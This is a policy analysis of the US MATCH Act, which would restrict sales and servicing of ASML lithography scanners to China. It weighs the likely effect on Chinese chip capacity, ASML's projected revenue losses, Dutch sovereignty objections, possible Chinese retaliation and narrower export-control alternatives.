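Supporters attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. According to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, the House passed an earlier version of the 2027 defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Negotiators then had to agree on a text with the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December to attach the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills, both on AI chips.

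On the evening of 8 December, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which included the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that morning that the MATCH Act might slip into the next year. If it does, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, because unpassed bills expire with the old one.

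Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the version of the MATCH Act in the defence bill was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China. That resembles the April bill's fallback, but it is unclear from his account how much of the factory embargo or the servicing ban has survived.

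The US defence bill would press allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Swedish in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). This is weaker than the April bill, which would require Washington to ban the servicing if allies refused. Techkoll expected the House Rules Committee to take up the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. If both pass it, President Trump still has to sign it.

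### How much capacity would China lose?

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to slow China's production of advanced chips. China already can't buy EUV scanners or the best immersion models, so the act would mainly stop sales of older machines, which Chinese fabs use for both advanced and ordinary chips. Baumgartner said his bill would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China, but taken literally, that describes the existing controls better than the bill.

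The Dutch government fears that the act could help China build its own chip industry faster while hurting European industry, according to IO+'s *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Dutch members of parliament that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect.

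The two sides disagree mostly about timing. The Dutch have the better short-term case on the sales ban. Advanced logic probably needs only about 50 of the roughly 350 ASML immersion scanners in China, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting the output of AI chips. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines to keep expanding for three years. If so, a ban on new scanners would not slow them until about 2030, and UBS expects Chinese immersion scanners to reach volume production between 2028 and 2031. The ban might therefore begin to hurt Chinese fabs just as they were finding a substitute, at about the time the act would expire.

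The sponsors have a better answer than critics usually admit, because the factory embargo also covers Chinese toolmakers. It would create demand for Chinese scanners but also cut off their foreign parts. The April text names SMEE and nine other equipment companies as deserving comprehensive controls, and its general wording covers Aishengna and Yuliangsheng without naming them. BIS has restricted American supplies to Chinese toolmakers since 2022, and the MATCH Act would extend that policy to Dutch, Japanese and other allied suppliers. For example, a Japanese laser for a Chinese scanner would need a licence that officials would be required to refuse. This would slow a company like Yuliangsheng if it still depends on foreign parts, but it would do little to stop toolmakers from using lenses taken from old machines already in China.

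Stopping servicing could have an earlier effect than stopping sales. IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, the yields of Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. It gives no data for that estimate, and Chinese engineers would probably keep many machines running for longer. But the estimate is about yields, which should fall before scanners stop working altogether. A fab making large AI dies already loses many of them, so a small increase in defects would hurt it more than it would hurt a fab making small, simple chips.

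But the same repairs also keep ordinary production going. If ASML could not service a scanner at a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars, the resulting shortage would affect foreign carmakers that buy those chips as well as China. The sponsors could reply that a country should not depend on China for these chips. That is a reason to build factories elsewhere, but building them takes years and the bill allows only months.

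### What would ASML lose?

The three estimates of ASML's losses measure slightly different things. The shares in the table are of the €44 billion to €45 billion in sales that ASML expects for 2026.

| Estimate | Amount | Share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, an investment research firm: Chinese sales under threat | €5–7 billion | 11–16% |
| Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief: effect of a full servicing ban | About €6.2–6.8 billion | 14–15% |
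| IO+: sales at risk | Up to $9 billion (about €8.3 billion) | Up to 19% |

The first comes from ABC News and the second from IO+'s article on the Dutch rejection. The third is from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which drew on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. It is nearly all of the €9 billion that ASML expects to earn in China this year.

Dassen's figure is too large to represent servicing alone. In 2025 ASML earned about €8 billion worldwide from servicing, upgrades and everything else apart from new machines. A loss of 14 to 15% of 2025 revenue would have been €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, more than half of that €8 billion, and China is unlikely to account for so much of it. Dassen was probably including lost machine sales, since few fabs would buy a scanner that nobody was allowed to repair. He expected operating profit to fall slightly more,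 by 16 to 17%, so ASML seems to earn at least its usual margins on this business.

Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of the lost demand to other customers because its machines are in short supply. That may be true of ASML's total revenue, since the company could put more effort into EUV, but it is less convincing for immersion scanners. If China bought about 74 of the 131 that ASML sold in 2025, customers elsewhere would have to buy more than twice as many as they did to replace China's purchases. Memory makers are expanding quickly to supply AI data centres, so they might buy many of those scanners, but probably not that many every year.

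A loss of this size would hurt ASML but not threaten its existence. The Dutch government also has to consider the many Dutch suppliers that ASML supports. The government can also reasonably object that Washington is making the decision while a Dutch company bears much of the cost.

### Fairness and sovereignty

The bill's opening section calls for a "level global playing field". American toolmakers have a real grievance, because their Dutch and Japanese competitors have kept Chinese customers that American companies had to give up.

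American companies would not regain those customers under the bill, because within the same 150 days BIS would have to bring all American-made versions of the covered tools under its own countrywide controls and put comprehensive restrictions on the covered facilities. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA would lose business too, particularly at older fabs belonging to SMIC and Hua Hong. They would benefit mainly by no longer losing sales to rivals in Japan and Europe.

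The Dutch government objects to the bill's method more than its aim. According to IO+, the foreign ministry called the extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" and insisted that export controls remain a national decision. The government prefers targeted licences and says controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily. ABC News reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, because rules and agreements already exist. The claim that it is unnecessary is harder to defend, since the existing rules let ASML sell a 1965i to an advanced fab without a licence, and nobody outside the Dutch government knows how many 1980i sales it approves.

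Critics in Europe also accuse Washington of inconsistency, because it would stop Dutch scanner sales while letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China. The defence bill would partly address this by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China for 18 months. But Faisal reports that Washington still allows sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. The Dutch could reasonably ask why an American company can get licences for its older products while ASML would face a policy of denial for its own.

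ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Dutch lower house had asked the US Congress not to pass the Match Act "in this form". A week later, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) described a letter from the house to its American counterparts, a step parliaments rarely take. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December. According to EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026), Prime Minister Jetten planned to join the talks the following week, when the US House might already have voted.

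Other European governments back Jetten. The European Commission does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, even though the most accurate immersion scanners have been on the EU's control list since November 2025. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, have argued that selective enforcement could damage European trust in American leadership on technology policy.

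### Could Washington force ASML to comply?

Kenneth Manusama, a Dutch specialist on the United States, told EenVandaag that international law allows Washington to pass such an act. He was less sure that Washington had the power to make the act work, which he thought depended on whether the Netherlands gave in.

The United States has a stronger legal case for controlling parts than for controlling whole machines. Few people would deny that it can stop a California company's laser from going into a scanner for SMIC. Claiming control over a Dutch scanner because one of its circuit boards holds a chip made with American tools is much more contentious. The April bill allows either approach, and officials who wanted to limit the dispute could start with parts.

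ASML would find it hard to defy such a rule because it needs Cymer's lasers and has a large business in the United States. But cutting ASML off from all American parts would also stop the supply of EUV scanners that TSMC and Intel need, and American AI companies depend on chips made with those scanners. Washington would have to punish ASML for sales to China without disrupting its sales to everyone else.

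The Reagan administration tried something similar in 1982 to delay a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June it extended an American ban on oil and gas equipment to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The United States penalised several of them, but lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead.

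The Netherlands has less reason to order ASML to defy Washington than Britain and France had to protect the pipeline in 1982. The European governments wanted the gas and disagreed with the American policy, while the Netherlands already restricts its best scanners and has accepted American requests to extend its controls. But the 1982 sanctions failed even though the United States controlled the technology, because it was unwilling to keep punishing its allies' companies. The MATCH Act would make such punishment harder to avoid by requiring officials to act after the deadline, whatever the state of the talks.

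A ban could also weaken later American controls. If foreign companies expect Washington to use any American part as grounds for control, they have a reason to buy parts elsewhere. ASML could not quickly replace Cymer's lasers, although Gigaphoton of Japan makes similar ones. Smaller toolmakers with simpler machines could probably change suppliers sooner.

### How could Beijing respond?

The Chinese government denounced the plan in July, when supporters were moving the three export-control measures into the defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, treats the measures' move into the bill as a new escalation in the technological rivalry.

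Beijing could restrict exports of metals, as it did with gallium and germanium in 2023, or act against European companies in China. IO+ notes that a servicing ban would also expose ASML to legal risk under China's blocking rules, which let Beijing forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified attempts to control Chinese trade with other countries. ASML could break Chinese law if it stopped repairing SMIC's scanners because of an American order.

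That risk depends partly on whose rule ASML is following. The blocking rules are meant for cases like an American ban on exports from Veldhoven, whereas a Dutch ban on the same shipments would be an ordinary national export control. ASML might therefore be legally safer if the Dutch government imposed the ban. But the Dutch government would then be the more obvious target for retaliation, which may be one reason it does not want to act.

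Beijing has threatened retaliation at every stage, and the Netherlands has still extended its control list several times. The threat is therefore not a decisive argument against controls, but it is a better argument for sharing the losses that retaliation would cause. The April bill would require officials to tell Congress what incentives they could offer allies, but does not itself provide any money or protection if China retaliates.

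### Narrower alternatives

The American Enterprise Institute favours thresholds based on what a machine can do. For immersion scanners, this would have nearly the same result as a ban on the whole class. If the threshold is resolution, all immersion scanners fall on the same side of it. If it is overlay, the limit has to be much higher than today's 2.40 nm. The tightest wires in SMIC's 7 nm process have a pitch of 40 nm, which leaves a margin of 10 nm for placing each cut. If a fab can let overlay errors use up half of that margin, the limit would have to be about 5 nm, which would cover even ASML's 2007 immersion scanner, at 4.6 nm.

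A capability threshold would still have advantages over the April text. Regulators could apply it to new kinds of machine, and companies could check a machine's specification against it. It would also exempt dry scanners, whereas the MATCH Act's comparison with the world's market leader might not. But no scanner threshold can make advanced chips physically impossible to produce. With two rounds of spacers, even a good dry scanner could reach the pitch of SMIC's finest wires. The cuts would need so many extra masks that the process would probably be commercially unviable, but SMIC already runs processes that a commercial company would avoid.

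Controls on parts are more promising because they affect the machines China already has. The Dutch government can refuse licences for specially designed parts and software for the better immersion scanners at SMIC's advanced fabs while continuing to approve them for a company making 28 nm chips. It needs no new law to do this, and Washington would not have to claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine. An older fab could still pass a spare part or a whole scanner to an advanced one, but ASML's engineers would be working at the older fabs and might notice if parts went missing. A complete servicing ban would remove those engineers.

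Continuing to sell weaker machines is instead meant to keep Chinese fabs from adopting local scanners. The engineer @lithos_graphein makes the best case for this, but the argument requires a machine that is good enough for 28 nm chips and too poor for 7 nm ones. The overlay calculation suggests that no immersion scanner meets this requirement if a fab is willing to accept low yields. Selling only to older fabs would come closer to allowing 28 nm production while preventing 7 nm, if the Dutch checked where the machines went and what they were used to make.

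A negotiated agreement could combine some of these measures. The Netherlands and Japan could list every immersion scanner, refuse sales and parts to advanced fabs and their suppliers, and keep case-by-case licences for other buyers. This would close the gap for the 1965i and make SMIC's existing machines harder to maintain without shutting down ordinary chip production. Washington would have to trust Dutch officials to refuse the right applications, so the Dutch would probably have to share their licensing decisions with it in confidence. The MATCH Act's sponsors could object that American officials have been asking for something like this since 2022, and that the first Dutch order came almost eleven months after the American rules.

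The threat of the act may make such an agreement easier to reach. The Dutch parliament rejected the bill "in this form", and Jetten has promised to look for "a common solution". But the agreement would not satisfy the April text, which requires allies to refuse immersion scanners to every Chinese-owned fab. Unless negotiators have changed that requirement in the defence bill, American officials would have to impose their own controls even on an ally that had agreed to stop supplying advanced fabs.
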